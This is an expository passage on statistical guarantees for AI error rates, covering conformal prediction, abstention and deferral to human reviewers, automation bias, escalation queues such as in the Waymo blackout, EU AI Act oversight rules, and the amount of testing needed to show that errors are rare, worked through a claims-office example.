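A limit on average loss can still allow serious errors. Angelopoulos and Bates apply the method to images of gut polyps and limit the average share of polyp pixels that the model misses to 10%. A model could meet that limit by missing a tenth of every polyp, or by missing one polyp in ten completely.

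Some losses don't fall steadily as the system becomes more cautious. For example, a stricter threshold can raise or lower the error rate among accepted answers. *Learn then Test* covers these losses and gives a high-probability guarantee. The office lists possible settings in advance. For each setting, it tests the hypothesis that the true risk exceeds the limit, and keeps the setting only if the calibration data would be very unlikely under that hypothesis. It must also correct for the number of tests, as it did when it certified an abstention threshold.

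Learn then Test can enforce several limits at once. In one of Angelopoulos and Bates's examples, a system may reject at most 5% of ordinary inputs as unfamiliar and must achieve 90% coverage on the inputs it keeps.

The choice of statistical test matters a lot when the limit is low. The simplest general test, based on Hoeffding's inequality, gives a p-value of exp(−2n(α − r)²), where α is the limit and r is the average loss on the n calibration cases. If the office sees no errors in 999 cases and wants to certify a 1% limit, this p-value is 0.82, which is no evidence of safety. The exact binomial test, which works only for right-or-wrong losses, gives 0.00004. Certifying a single setting at 95% confidence would take about 15,000 error-free cases with the first test and 299 with the second.

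### Sets of free-text answers

An open question doesn't come with a list of 30 possible answers, so the model has to generate the candidates. Wang, Fan and Wang (2025), in *SAFER*, do this in two stages:

- **Sampling.** The model answers each calibration question many times, up to a fixed maximum. The method finds the smallest number of samples for which, with 95% confidence, the chance of getting no acceptable answer is at most α. If even the maximum isn't enough, the system declines to give any guarantee at that level.
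- **Filtering.** Among the questions for which the samples include an acceptable answer, conformal risk control sets a threshold on the probability the model gave to each answer. The system discards the less probable ones, and the chance of discarding every acceptable answer is at most β.

The two limits combine to α + β − αβ, which is 14.5% when α = 5% and β = 10%. At these settings, Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, missed 13.2% of TriviaQA questions, and four other models missed between 12.5% and 13.8%. Filtering at β = 10% reduced Llama's average set from 7.9 answers to 5.5, so a user typically still has five or six answers to choose from, and about one time in eight none of them is acceptable.

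An earlier method, TRON, assumed that the model would produce an acceptable answer to every question if sampled enough times. With a 3% limit on the sampling stage, one model missed more than 6% of TriviaQA questions. *SAFER* does not make this assumption, but its combined guarantee deserves some caution because the paper attaches 95% confidence to the combined limit, whereas conformal risk control alone guarantees a limit only on average. The observed miss rates also varied by about 1.6 percentage points, so some trials probably exceeded 14.5%.

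### Removing doubtful statements

A medical summary contains many statements, and the reader needs all of them to be right. In 2024, Mohri and Hashimoto proposed *conformal factuality*, which splits a model's answer into statements, scores each one and deletes those below a cutoff. It can also make a statement less specific, for example by changing "surgery on May 3" to "surgery in May."

The method chooses the cutoff with the same rank argument. For each calibration answer, people label the statements, and the designer finds the lowest cutoff at which every remaining statement is supported. With 99 calibration answers, using the 90th smallest of these cutoffs gives a 90% chance that every statement left in a new answer is supported. Mohri and Hashimoto reported guarantees of 80% to 90% while keeping most of the original text.

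Much higher guarantees are hard to achieve because every remaining statement must be right, and the chance of an error grows with the length of the summary, as it does with the number of steps an agent takes. The method may therefore have to delete a lot. The guarantee doesn't cover omissions, so an empty summary would satisfy it, as would one that leaves out the patient's allergy.

Cherian, Gibbs and Candès later let the guaranteed level vary with the question. On a hard question, the user gets a weaker guarantee but a fuller answer, rather than one that is almost empty. They also trained the scores so that the method keeps more statements.

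### Counting only the answers that are used

If the manager automatically processes every claim whose conformal set contains a single category, more than 1% of those categories could be wrong, because the 99% coverage is an average over all claims. For example, if 4,000 of the 10,000 daily claims have single-category sets and all 100 misses are among them, the error rate on the automated claims is 2.5%. Angelopoulos and Bates recommend measuring coverage separately for sets of different sizes, which would reveal the problem but not fix it.

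Wang, Aniri and colleagues (2025), in *LEC*, tried to control the error rate among accepted answers directly, with an average guarantee. Their rule accepts a threshold if, on the calibration set,

errors among accepted answers + 1 ≤ α × number of accepted answers

and then uses the loosest threshold that passes. With a 5% limit, 20 accepted answers may contain no errors and 40 may contain one. On CommonsenseQA with that limit, Llama-3.2-3B kept 19.6% of its right answers, compared with 11.9% for the high-probability method *COIN*.

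The same rule can route questions between two models. The first model answers if its uncertainty is low enough. Otherwise the question goes to the second, and the system abstains if both are too uncertain. The calibration set determines both thresholds together. With a 15% limit, Qwen2.5-3B alone averaged 3,338 accepted correct answers, Llama-3.1-8B alone averaged 3,080, and the pair averaged 3,452.

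The benefit was smaller for the stronger Qwen2.5-14B. With a 10% limit, adding Llama raised the number of accepted right answers only from 3,721 to 3,738. The researchers point out that none of their three Qwen models could meet a 5% limit alone, and that each could when paired with Llama. But every pair gave the same 1,776 right answers as Llama alone, to within a fraction of an answer, so routing added almost nothing. The 5% limit also greatly reduced the number of right answers accepted, since Llama alone gave 3,727 with a 30% limit.

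A later paper with the same lead author shows that the rule's guarantee is false as stated. *Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration for Selection-Conditioned Risk Control in Large Language Models* (Wang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) gives a counterexample with 25 calibration cases and a 20% limit, in which the true error rate among accepted answers is 20.8%. The routing guarantee relies on the same step in the proof, so it is in doubt.

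The step fails because the error count can move in either direction as the threshold loosens. Enlarging a conformal set can turn a miss into a hit but never the reverse, whereas accepting more answers makes the rule easier to satisfy when they are right and harder when they are wrong. The loosest threshold that passes therefore tends to be one where the system happens to perform better on the calibration set than it does in general.

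The repaired method, SC-LEC, first uses separate labelled cases to certify a strict threshold with some room to spare. It then lets the calibration set loosen that threshold by a limited amount. The following results are for a 20% limit, and each entry gives the answer rate followed by the selective risk:

| Test and model | Original rule | Strict threshold | Repaired method |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge, Qwen2.5-7B | 99.8%, 10.4% | 80.6%, 4.1% | 92.8%, 7.8% |
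| CommonsenseQA, Qwen2.5-32B | 99.96%, 16.0% | 67.3%, 5.4% | 77.5%, 7.8% |
| TriviaQA, Qwen2.5-32B | 63.8%, 20.2% | 37.2%, 9.9% | 39.0%, 10.4% |
| TriviaQA, Qwen2.5-7B | 34.7%, 19.9% | 0.4%, 12.2% | 0.4%, 12.2% |

The valid guarantee lowered Qwen2.5-32B's answer rate on CommonsenseQA by 22 percentage points, even though the model could have answered nearly every question and stayed below the error limit. On TriviaQA, the smaller model answered almost no questions. Wang and colleagues also report that Learn then Test had a higher answer rate than the repaired method in 51 of 60 comparisons. For now, an office that wants to control errors among accepted answers should probably use Learn then Test.

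### Groups and individual cases

Like an average error rate, average coverage can hide large differences between groups. The recipe above keeps the average set small, but it tends to leave out the right category too often on hard groups, such as handwritten claims, and less often than necessary on easy ones. Angelopoulos and Bates describe a different score, based on adding categories from most to least probable until the right one is included. This score usually spreads the misses more evenly but produces larger sets.

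To guarantee 99% coverage for handwritten claims, the office can calibrate them separately, so that the rank argument applies within the group. To get useful sets, it needs at least 99 labelled handwritten claims for calibration, because with fewer, every handwritten claim would get a set of all 30 categories. With exactly 99, the standard deviation of the miss rate is one percentage point. The office could also guarantee coverage for each true category, so that it doesn't consistently miss a rare treatment, but for 30 categories it would need at least 2,970 labelled claims.

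Group guarantees also have drawbacks when the system abstains instead of offering sets. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* compares one threshold for all questions with separate thresholds for easy, medium and hard ones, with a 10% limit on errors. When the mix of groups shifted, the single threshold broke the limit in up to 47% of trials. With an unchanged mix, it still broke the limit in 9% to 11% of trials on ARC-Challenge, above the 5% target. The paper attributes this to a small calibration set. Another likely cause is that the method picks the loosest of 100 thresholds without correcting for the number it tries.

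Separate thresholds had no violations in 500 trials for two of the three models. But Qwen3-4B's answer rate fell from 85% to 48%, and Llama-3.1-8B's from 70% to 48%. Qwen's selective risk fell to 1.8%, far below the 10% limit, so much of the drop in answers came from having to be certain that every group stayed within the limit.

The manager might go further and ask for 99% coverage on every individual claim. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that when inputs vary continuously, so that no exact input is likely to repeat, no useful method can guarantee this without assumptions about the data. Suppose a method for predicting treatment costs did have this guarantee. The proof starts with one claim and an absurd cost for it, say \$1 billion.

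Suppose a second world is the same as ours except that, very rarely, this exact claim appears and its true cost is \$1 billion. There, the guarantee requires the method to include \$1 billion in this claim's set at least 99% of the time. But 999 calibration claims from that world would almost certainly look like 999 from ours, so the method must do the same in ours. The same argument applies to every claim and every absurd cost, so the method must give infinitely wide ranges at least 99% of the time, even when the real data are well behaved.

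Designers can avoid this result by assuming something about the data, such as that similar claims have similar costs. They can also settle for a guarantee that covers groups large enough to appear many times in the calibration set. In either case, a claimant can't take the 99% as the probability that the office's set for her own claim contains the true value.

### When conditions change

Conformal guarantees also depend on the new cases resembling the calibration cases. Sometimes the mix of inputs changes but the right answer for each input stays the same, which statisticians call *covariate shift*. If the designer knows how the mix has changed, they can restore the average guarantee by giving each calibration case a weight equal to its probability under the new conditions divided by its probability under the old ones.

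Suppose 10% of the office's calibration claims are handwritten, but after it takes over another insurer, half of its new claims are. Each handwritten calibration claim gets a weight of 5, and each typed one a weight of 0.56. This weighting reduces precision. The 1,000 calibration claims are now equivalent to 360 by a common measure of effective sample size, the square of the sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares. The standard deviation of the miss rate rises from 0.3 to about 0.5 percentage points. Weighting can't help with a new billing code, because there are no old claims with that code to give more weight to.

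If conditions drift gradually, the office can give more weight to recent cases. Angelopoulos and Bates give a bound for this approach:

coverage ≥ 1 − α − 2 × Σ wᵢεᵢ

Here wᵢ is the weight of calibration case i, and εᵢ is the distance between that case's distribution and the new case's, measured as the largest difference in the probability they assign to any event. The weights are scaled to add up to just under 1. If every εᵢ is 0.5%, coverage could fall from 99% to 98%, which would double the miss rate.

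Nobody knows these distances in practice, so the bound mostly shows what to aim for. Angelopoulos and Bates tried the idea on temperature forecasts, using only the most recent scores to set each threshold. When the data jumped to a period the forecasting model had never seen, coverage soon returned to its 90% target. A method that weighted all past scores equally did worse. But they could not calculate a formal guarantee, and they used judgment to decide how many recent scores to include.

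*Adaptive conformal inference*, which Gibbs and Candès introduced in 2021, doesn't require exchangeability at all. It adjusts the miss rate used to build the sets after every case:

new working rate = old working rate + γ × (target rate − miss)

where "miss" is 1 if the last set missed and 0 if it didn't, and γ controls the speed of adjustment. Suppose the target is 1% and γ is 0.01. A miss lowers the working rate from 1% to 0.01%, and each hit raises it by 0.01 percentage points. With 999 calibration claims, the next nine sets would contain all 30 categories, because the working rate would still be below 0.1%.

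A set containing every category can't miss, so the working rate can't fall far below zero. This limits how far misses can exceed the target. If the office starts the working rate at 1%, it will have at most 101 misses in 10,000 claims, however the claims change. The guarantee doesn't cover when those misses occur or how useful the other sets are. For example, a system that offered all 30 categories for 99 claims and none for the hundredth would also have a miss rate of 1%.

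The method also depends on prompt feedback. The office has to know the right category for each claim to update the working rate after it, but its examiners recheck only 200 of the 10,000 claims a day. If the office updates only on those 200, the guarantee covers only them. Here too, extending it to the rest requires the 200 to be a random sample. A sudden change could also affect thousands of claims before the examiners had checked enough of them for the sets to widen.

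## When should a case go to a person?

Abstention and conformal sets both leave work for an examiner, who also makes mistakes, especially on the hard claims that a model leaves undecided. *Escalation* means passing a case from the model to a person to decide. It reduces errors only if the person is more likely than the model to get that case right.

### The escalation threshold

Let p be the chance that the model is wrong about a claim, h the chance that an examiner is wrong about it, C the cost of an error and r the cost of a review. The office should escalate when

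p × C > r + h × C, or equivalently p > h + r/C

The withheld claims are probably larger and harder than average, so suppose an error on one costs \$400, a review costs \$6, and examiners get 3% of these claims wrong. The threshold is then 3% + 6/400 = 4.5%. If examiners never erred, the calculation would reduce to Chow's rule, with a threshold of 1.5%.

At a 70% answer rate, the model refers 3,000 claims a day to examiners, including 180 that it would have gotten wrong. If examiners get 3% of those 3,000 wrong, they make 90 errors. The model makes another 20 on the claims it decides, for a total of about 110 wrong decisions a day. That is down from 200 but far above the budget of 20. It is also slightly more than the 100 a day that examiners made when they decided every claim, although they now decide only 30% as many.

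The office's total depends heavily on how often the examiners err. This table shows wrong decisions a day, assuming the same human error rate on every withheld claim:

| Answer rate | Examiners err on 3% | Examiners err on 1% | Examiners err on 0.2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 132 | 52 | 20 |
| 70% | 110 | 50 | 26 |
| 80% | 100 | 60 | 44 |
| 100% | 200 | 200 | 200 |

If examiners get 3% of claims wrong, letting the model answer 80% of claims produces fewer errors than letting it answer 70%, because the model gets about 20 of the extra 1,000 claims wrong and examiners would get 30 wrong. To meet the budget, the office needs examiners who get only 0.2% of the hardest 4,000 claims wrong.

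Giving examiners information the model lacks might reduce errors enough to justify escalation, but telling them to be careful is unlikely to. Suppose a misread amount costs \$400, and a smudge leaves the model with a 50% chance of misreading it. An examiner looking at the same scan might have a 49% chance, so escalation would save an expected \$4 and cost \$6. If the examiner phones the clinic and the chance of error falls to 1%, the expected saving is \$196, which easily justifies the call.

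### Learning to defer

A threshold on the model's confidence does not reflect how h varies from claim to claim. *Learning to defer* trains a system to account for both the model's weaknesses and the person's strengths. *Predict Responsibly* (Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, 2017) gives the example of a model that is bad at recognizing melanomas without pigment. A system that accounts only for this weakness passes these cases to a doctor, but if the doctor is even worse at recognizing them, the model should decide.

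The researchers tested the idea on records of criminal defendants, using a second classifier to simulate the person. This simulated person had information that the model lacked, but the researchers randomly reversed 30% of its decisions about younger defendants, which made it less accurate overall than the model. The system learned to defer more often on older defendants than on younger ones. The best combinations of the model and the simulated person were more accurate than either alone.

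Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, showed how to train one network to do both jobs. It has an output for each possible answer and one more for "defer." For each training case, the network minimizes

−log(probability of the right answer) − R × log(probability of "defer")

where R is 1 if the person got the case right and 0 otherwise. Mozannar and Sontag prove that the ideal solution defers exactly when the person is at least as likely to be right as the model's best answer. This version ignores the cost of a review, but designers can add one. *Realizable H-Consistent and Bayes-Consistent Loss Functions for Learning to Defer* (2024) uses a multiple of the expert's error plus a fixed charge, the same form as the office's r + h × C.

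Mozannar and Sontag tried their method on small photographs, using real annotators' labels to simulate a person who was right 95.2% of the time. When they estimated the model's and the person's confidence separately and gave each image to whichever had the higher estimate, the combination got 95.1% right, no better than the person alone. Their jointly trained network classified fewer of the images (52% instead of 79%) and left the rest to the person, and that combination got 96.3% right.

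Combining two decision-makers can also be less fair than using either alone. In another of their tests, a classifier flagged harmless tweets as hateful or offensive more often when they were in African-American English. The gap was 23 percentage points for the classifier alone and 3 for a simulated reviewer alone, but 45 for a combination of the two based on separate confidence scores.

To use these methods, the claims office needs a record of its examiners' decisions on claims whose right answers it knows. It may also need to retrain the system when staff change. According to *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025), later researchers extended learning to defer to handle several experts, which would let an office send surgical claims to one examiner and dental claims to another.

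### Sending scans to radiologists

Regulation or the vendor's rights often prevent hospitals from retraining a diagnostic model. *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis* (Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues, 2022) introduces CoDoC, which learns only when to defer to clinicians and needs only the model's confidence score from the model. CoDoC uses past cases to estimate whether the model or the clinicians do better at each score. It defers in the ranges where the clinicians do better, and a setting controls how heavily a missed disease counts relative to a false alarm.

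Researchers tested CoDoC on mammograms from 25,856 British women. In the UK, two people read each mammogram and a third may settle disagreements. CoDoC decided some cases and sent the rest to this process. Together they detected about as many cancers as the process did when it handled every case. False alarms fell from 3.9% to 3.1% of women without cancer, and human readings per case fell from 2.1 to 0.7.

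CoDoC was less useful for choosing which patients in Bangladesh needed a tuberculosis test. It improved three of five commercial X-ray models but not the two best. Dvijotham and colleagues then trained the deferral rule on the same cases used to evaluate it, which gives it an unfair advantage, and still found almost no room for improvement. Where those two models' scores suggested doubt, radiologists were not right often enough for deferral to help.

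All these results come from simulations on past cases. The simulations assume that clinicians would read a stream of difficult, escalated scans as well as they had read the usual mix. The Swedish MASAI trial tested a different arrangement in a working screening program. Between April 2021 and December 2022, it randomly assigned about 106,000 women to AI-supported screening or to standard reading by two radiologists.

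In *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, by Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, the AI gave each examination in the AI group a risk score from 1 to 10, with about a tenth of examinations at each level. One radiologist read the examinations scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The radiologists saw the score, and for scores of 8 to 10 they could also see marks on suspicious areas.

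*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reports 61,248 readings in the AI group, 44% fewer than the 109,692 in the control group. Radiologists found 338 cancers with AI support and 262 without it, or 6.4 and 5.0 per 1,000 women. False alarms were about equally common in the two groups.

Some of the extra cancers found at screening might never have caused harm, so finding more doesn't show that fewer dangerous ones go unnoticed. The trial's main outcome was therefore *interval cancers*, which doctors diagnose after a screening that didn't detect them and before the next one is due. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, January 2026) reported 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI support and 1.76 without it, a ratio of 0.88 (95% confidence interval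 0.65 to 1.18). The researchers had decided in advance to accept an increase of up to 20%. The confidence interval excludes an increase that large, but it doesn't show that AI support reduces interval cancers. Sensitivity, the share of cancers that screening caught, was 80.5% with AI support and 73.8% without it.

This is strong evidence that radiologists can do less reading without missing more cancers. But a radiologist looked at every image, so the trial is not evidence for letting a model decide alone, as the claims model does on 70% of claims. The trial also doesn't show how much of the benefit came from assigning second readers by risk and how much came from the marks and scores. Sixteen radiologists at one site did all the readings, on images from one make of mammography machine.

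### How reviewers fail

*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when other evidence contradicts it. In a 2023 experiment, Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists grade mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. The most experienced group graded 82% of the images correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 46% when it was wrong. The least experienced group's accuracy fell from 80% to 20%.

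If the office's examiners saw the model's answers and corrected its errors only as often as the experienced radiologists did, they would leave about 98 of the 180 uncorrected. That is more than the 90 errors expected from a 3% human error rate, even before counting any mistakes on the other 2,820 claims.

The office can reduce the problem by having examiners decide before they see the model's answer. MASAI did this in part. Its radiologists first read each image without the AI's marks, but they already knew the risk score. Examiners can also trust a model too little. *Calibrating Reliance*, by Cabitza, Campagner and Tontini, describes both over-reliance and disuse among clinicians who get a second opinion from an AI.

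Another problem is that people often miss what they rarely see. In a 2005 study by Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, volunteers looked for tools in cluttered images that resembled airport baggage scans. They missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did.

Reviewing the 7,000 claims that the model decides would put examiners in this position, because only about one in 350 is wrong. The review would cost \$42,000 a day. If examiners caught 70% of the 20 errors, they would prevent 14, worth \$5,600 at \$400 each. The office could keep examiners alert by mixing in old claims with known errors, as airports do with fake images of weapons. This would also let the manager measure directly how many errors her examiners miss.

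In mammography, too, most images show no cancer. Lång and colleagues cite earlier studies in which the 10% of examinations with the highest risk scores contained 87% to 90% of the cancers found at screening. The radiologists who each worked alone on the remaining examinations therefore had even fewer cancers to find, and they knew that the scores were lower. The interval-cancer result suggests that these conditions didn't do serious harm.

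Frequent alerts can cause *alarm fatigue*, where people start to ignore them. Ancker and colleagues studied 112 primary-care clinicians in 2017 and found that each additional reminder during a patient's visit lowered the likelihood of accepting a reminder by 30%. When the claims model withholds 3,000 claims, it would have gotten 94% of them right. An examiner who has just approved 15 harmless claims in a row may not look closely at the sixteenth. Escalating only the 2,000 most doubtful claims would raise the share of model errors among escalated claims from 6% to 8%, and better confidence scores would raise it further.

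People may also lose skill when a machine does part of their job. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) examined colonoscopies at four Polish centers that had started using AI to help find adenomas, growths that can become cancerous. In colonoscopies done without AI, doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of patients before their center introduced AI and 22.4% afterwards. The study was observational, so changes in patients or workload may explain some of the drop.

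If the claims examiners' error rate on hard claims rose from 3% to 4%, they would make 30 more errors a day on the 3,000 withheld claims. New examiners might be especially prone to these errors because they would never practice on the easy claims. The 200 random claims that examiners recheck each day could help, provided they decide those claims without seeing the model's answer.

### When requests arrive together

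An escalation rule also has to fit the number of people available. Suppose one examiner handles the urgent treatment requests that the model won't approve and can decide μ = 6 an hour on average. If requests arrive at random at a rate of λ an hour and some take much longer than others, a standard queueing formula gives

average wait = λ / (μ × (μ − λ))

With three requests an hour, the average wait is 10 minutes. With five, the examiner is idle for a sixth of the day, but the average wait is 50 minutes. A further 10% increase, to 5.5 an hour, more than doubles the wait to 110 minutes, so the examiner may have no practical room for more requests even at five an hour. At six or more, the queue keeps growing for as long as that rate lasts.

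If the office doesn't have enough examiners, it should escalate the claims on which a review saves the most, meaning those with the largest (p − h) × C. It also needs spare capacity to catch up after a surge in withheld claims. Suppose the examiners can handle 3,300 withheld claims a day and normally receive 3,000. If a new billing code makes the model withhold 6,000 in one day, they end that day 2,700 claims behind and need nine more days to catch up.

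The queueing formula assumes that requests are independent, but a common cause can produce many at once. On December 20, 2025, a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco and turned off many traffic lights. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), its robotaxis treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes ask a person to confirm that it is safe to proceed. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but the requests created a backlog, and the delays added to congestion.

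Waymo (2026) gave more detail in a filing to California's utilities regulator. Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 of its vehicles were in the affected area at some point. The cars had no notable trouble with dark signals in the first few hours. Around 5 p.m., requests rose far above normal and response times grew. Waymo suspended its service about 55 minutes later. It counted 1,593 stops of two minutes or more in the area, though not all were at dark signals. More than 96% of the stops ended with the car driving on by itself.

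The surge also delayed people who needed to reach Waymo. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) reports from a city hearing that a 911 dispatcher spent 53 minutes on hold with Waymo's hotline for first responders. Starting in July 2026, a 2024 California law requires companies to let first responders reach a person within 30 seconds.

Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that about 70 remote assistants are on duty at any time for 3,000 vehicles, or one for every 43. That can work if cars seldom need help and don't all need it at once. Outsiders can't check how often they need it. Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that none of the seven companies Senator Ed Markey questioned disclosed how often remote assistants intervene.

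Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety, told Fortune (2025) that the stoppage looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure. This seems right, since asking for confirmation was a sensible precaution for each car but unworkable when hundreds asked at once. Waymo adopted the practice early in its deployment, when it had fewer cars. It has since added an alert for sudden increases in requests, and it can now mark an area as blacked out so cars there ask less often. It also told the hearing that it had improved staffing for major incidents.

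A remote assistant can also give bad advice. Waymo's cars can reject it, and all seven companies told Senator Markey that their cars would ignore dangerous instructions. But his office points to a federal investigation of a Waymo incident that casts doubt on this claim.

The claims office should decide in advance what happens when no examiner is available. For example, if nobody has looked at a request for urgent treatment within an hour, the system could approve it automatically. Some approvals would be mistaken, but no patient would have to wait more than an hour because of a backlog.

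### What European law requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret and override the system's outputs, and stop the system. For systems that identify people remotely, for example by their faces, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border authorities. Article 14 does not set a minimum share of errors that overseers must catch.

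These obligations don't apply yet. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on July 27, 2026, according to the law firm Cooley. *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, by the law firm Cuatrecasas, gives the new starting date as December 2, 2027, for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* gives August 2, 2028, for high-risk AI built into products, and says the delay should give companies time to get the technical standards they need. Annex III includes risk assessment and pricing for life and health insurance but doesn't expressly mention claims handling, so it isn't clear that Article 14 would cover the office's model.

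Some critics think oversight rules do harm. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green surveyed 41 such policies. He argued that people mostly can't perform the oversight the policies expect of them, so the policies make faulty algorithms look acceptable without making them safe. He proposed that before an agency adopts an algorithm, it should have to justify using one at all and show evidence that the planned oversight works.

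The evidence on automation bias supports Green's doubts about a reviewer who just sees an answer and clicks "approve." MASAI shows that a carefully designed review can work, but it doesn't refute him. Its radiologists were mostly very experienced and examined every image themselves, and the researchers measured how many cancers the radiologists missed. A rule requiring similar evidence for other systems would answer much of Green's objection. Article 14's general requirement for "effective" oversight could support such a rule if regulators interpret it strictly.

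The manager of the claims office can test whether human review helps without waiting for regulators. She can take 3,000 old claims with known answers and randomly assign a third to the model, a third to examiners, and a third to the model and examiners together. If the combination does no better than the model alone, as with the two best tuberculosis systems, the review adds delay and expense and lets the office blame an examiner for errors.

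## How much evidence shows that errors are rare?

The manager's trial can show whether human review helps, but it is too small to show that the office meets its error budget. Even if the model and the examiners together made no errors on their 1,000 claims, their true error rate could plausibly be 0.3%, which is above the 0.2% the budget allows.

### The rule of three

If a system's error rate is p and its errors are independent, it gets n cases in a row right with probability (1 − p)^n. At 95% confidence, the highest rate that n error-free cases leave plausible is the one that makes this probability 5%. Scholz (2007), in *Confidence Bounds & Intervals for Parameters*, solves for it:

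p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

This is the *rule of three*. The 3 is −ln 0.05 (2.996) rounded, and for 99% confidence it becomes 4.6. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, drug regulators require the rule for side effects that nobody had during a trial. If none of 1,500 patients has a stroke, the risk of stroke could still be 1 in 500.

Suppose the vendor says that at a 70% answer rate, the model gets at most 0.28% of its claims wrong. To support this with an error-free test, the office needs 3/0.0028, or about 1,070 claims. If errors appear, a larger number replaces the 3. *Confidence limits for the expectation* tabulates these numbers, which give:

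| Errors found | Number that replaces the 3 | Claims needed to support 0.28% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00 | 1,070 |
| 1 | 4.74 | 1,690 |
| 2 | 6.30 | 2,250 |
| 3 | 7.75 | 2,770 |
| 30 | 40.69 | 14,500 |

The smallest test takes little work, but it fails most models that meet the target. To have an 80% chance of getting all 1,070 claims right, a model needs an error rate of about 0.02%, one-thirteenth of the vendor's figure. A model with an error rate of 0.18% has about the same chance of passing a test of 14,500 claims that allows up to 30 errors.

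The manager also has to fix the size of the test in advance. Suppose she starts with 1,070 claims, extends the test to 1,690 if she finds an error, and extends it to 2,250 if she finds another. Each stage on its own has a 5% chance of passing a model whose true error rate is 0.28%, but the three stages together have a 9% chance.

### Rates that testing can't reach

The rule of three requires impractically long tests for very rare failures. A common target for aircraft is at most one catastrophic failure per billion hours. To support that at 95% confidence, a tester would need three billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years. Testing 10,000 copies at once would still take about 34 years.

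In their 1993 paper *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli considered a target ten times stricter, a one-in-a-billion chance of failure in a 10-hour flight. At that rate, even one failure would take an average of 1.14 million years to appear with one unit, or 114 years with 10,000 units tested at once.

They also considered whether a tester could extrapolate from the improvement that comes with fixing bugs. In one experiment, a program's chance of failure per input fell from 98% after the first fix to 0.08% after the sixth. If that trend continued, the program would meet the aircraft target after 23 fixes. But the last of those bugs would cause failures so rarely that finding it would take 340,000 years. For the other five programs, finding the last bug would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years.

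Systems that act rarely are easier to test. If a system handles one input a month, and testing each input takes a tenth of a second, Butler and Finelli's calculation gives 16 days of testing instead of 1.14 million years. They warn that slow systems usually take longer to run, and that somebody has to determine whether each answer is right. The claims office has the second problem, because its model could process a million old claims overnight, but examiners would need years to work out the right answers.

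Kalra and Paddock calculated in *Driving to Safety* (2016) that driverless cars would have to go 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that their death rate is no higher than the US rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. If the cars did cause deaths at the US rate, measuring their rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years with the same fleet. Injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so a few million injury-free miles could be enough to show that the cars' injury rate is no higher than the US rate.

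Kalra and Paddock concluded that test-driving alone can't demonstrate that autonomous cars are safe before they go on sale. The reliability researcher Lorenzo Strigini defends this conclusion for anyone whose only evidence is accident-free driving, in a December 2025 mailing-list discussion quoted in Jones (2025), *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*.

### What prior evidence can add

Littlewood and Strigini had asked in 1993 what other evidence could contribute. Their *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* treats reliability as a belief that an assessor updates after testing. An assessor who starts with almost no opinion and then sees a program run for t hours without failing should give it only about a 50% chance of surviving another t hours.

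A simple version of this approach shows how little testing adds. Suppose the assessor's uncertainty about the failure rate follows an exponential distribution. After failure-free testing, her median time to the next failure is her original median plus the hours of testing. To reach a median of a million hours with a thousand hours of testing, she must start with a median of 999,000. Nearly all of her confidence must come from other evidence, such as a proof or a record with similar programs. Littlewood and Strigini doubted that such evidence could justify the most extreme claims.

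More modest claims are easier to support, but the assessor still has to put her prior belief into numbers. Stating a full probability distribution would force her to invent details. *Conservative Bayesian inference* requires only statements she can defend, such as "I am 90% confident that the design meets its goal." It then uses the distribution consistent with those statements that leads to the least favorable conclusion.

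Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, applied this to driverless cars. Let θ be the prior confidence that a car's death rate is at or below a goal ε, and let p be the higher rate that the company wants to rule out. In the worst case, a car that meets the goal only just meets it, and a car that doesn't is only slightly worse than p, which makes it hard to expose. For 95% confidence, or odds of 19 to 1, the number of miles needed without a death is then about

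ln(19 × (1 − θ)/θ) / (p − ε)

Zhao and colleagues set p to the human death rate and ε to a hundredth of it. With 90% prior confidence in the goal, the company needs 69 million miles instead of 275 million. With 10% prior confidence, it needs 476 million, more than it would need with no prior evidence.

The formula also applies to the claims office. If the manager is 90% confident beforehand that the model's error rate is at most 0.1%, about 415 error-free claims support the vendor's 0.28% figure. If she is only 50% confident, she needs about 1,640.

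The method can never support a rate better than the goal, however long the car drives, because the assessor has stated no belief about better rates. A failure also greatly increases the number of miles required. In one example, a single death raised the requirement to 3.9 billion miles, compared with 1.15 billion for a standard analysis that treats all death rates as equally likely beforehand. The increase is so large because the method uses the worst case, which after a death is that cars meeting the goal almost never kill anyone. The death is then strong evidence that this car doesn't meet the goal.

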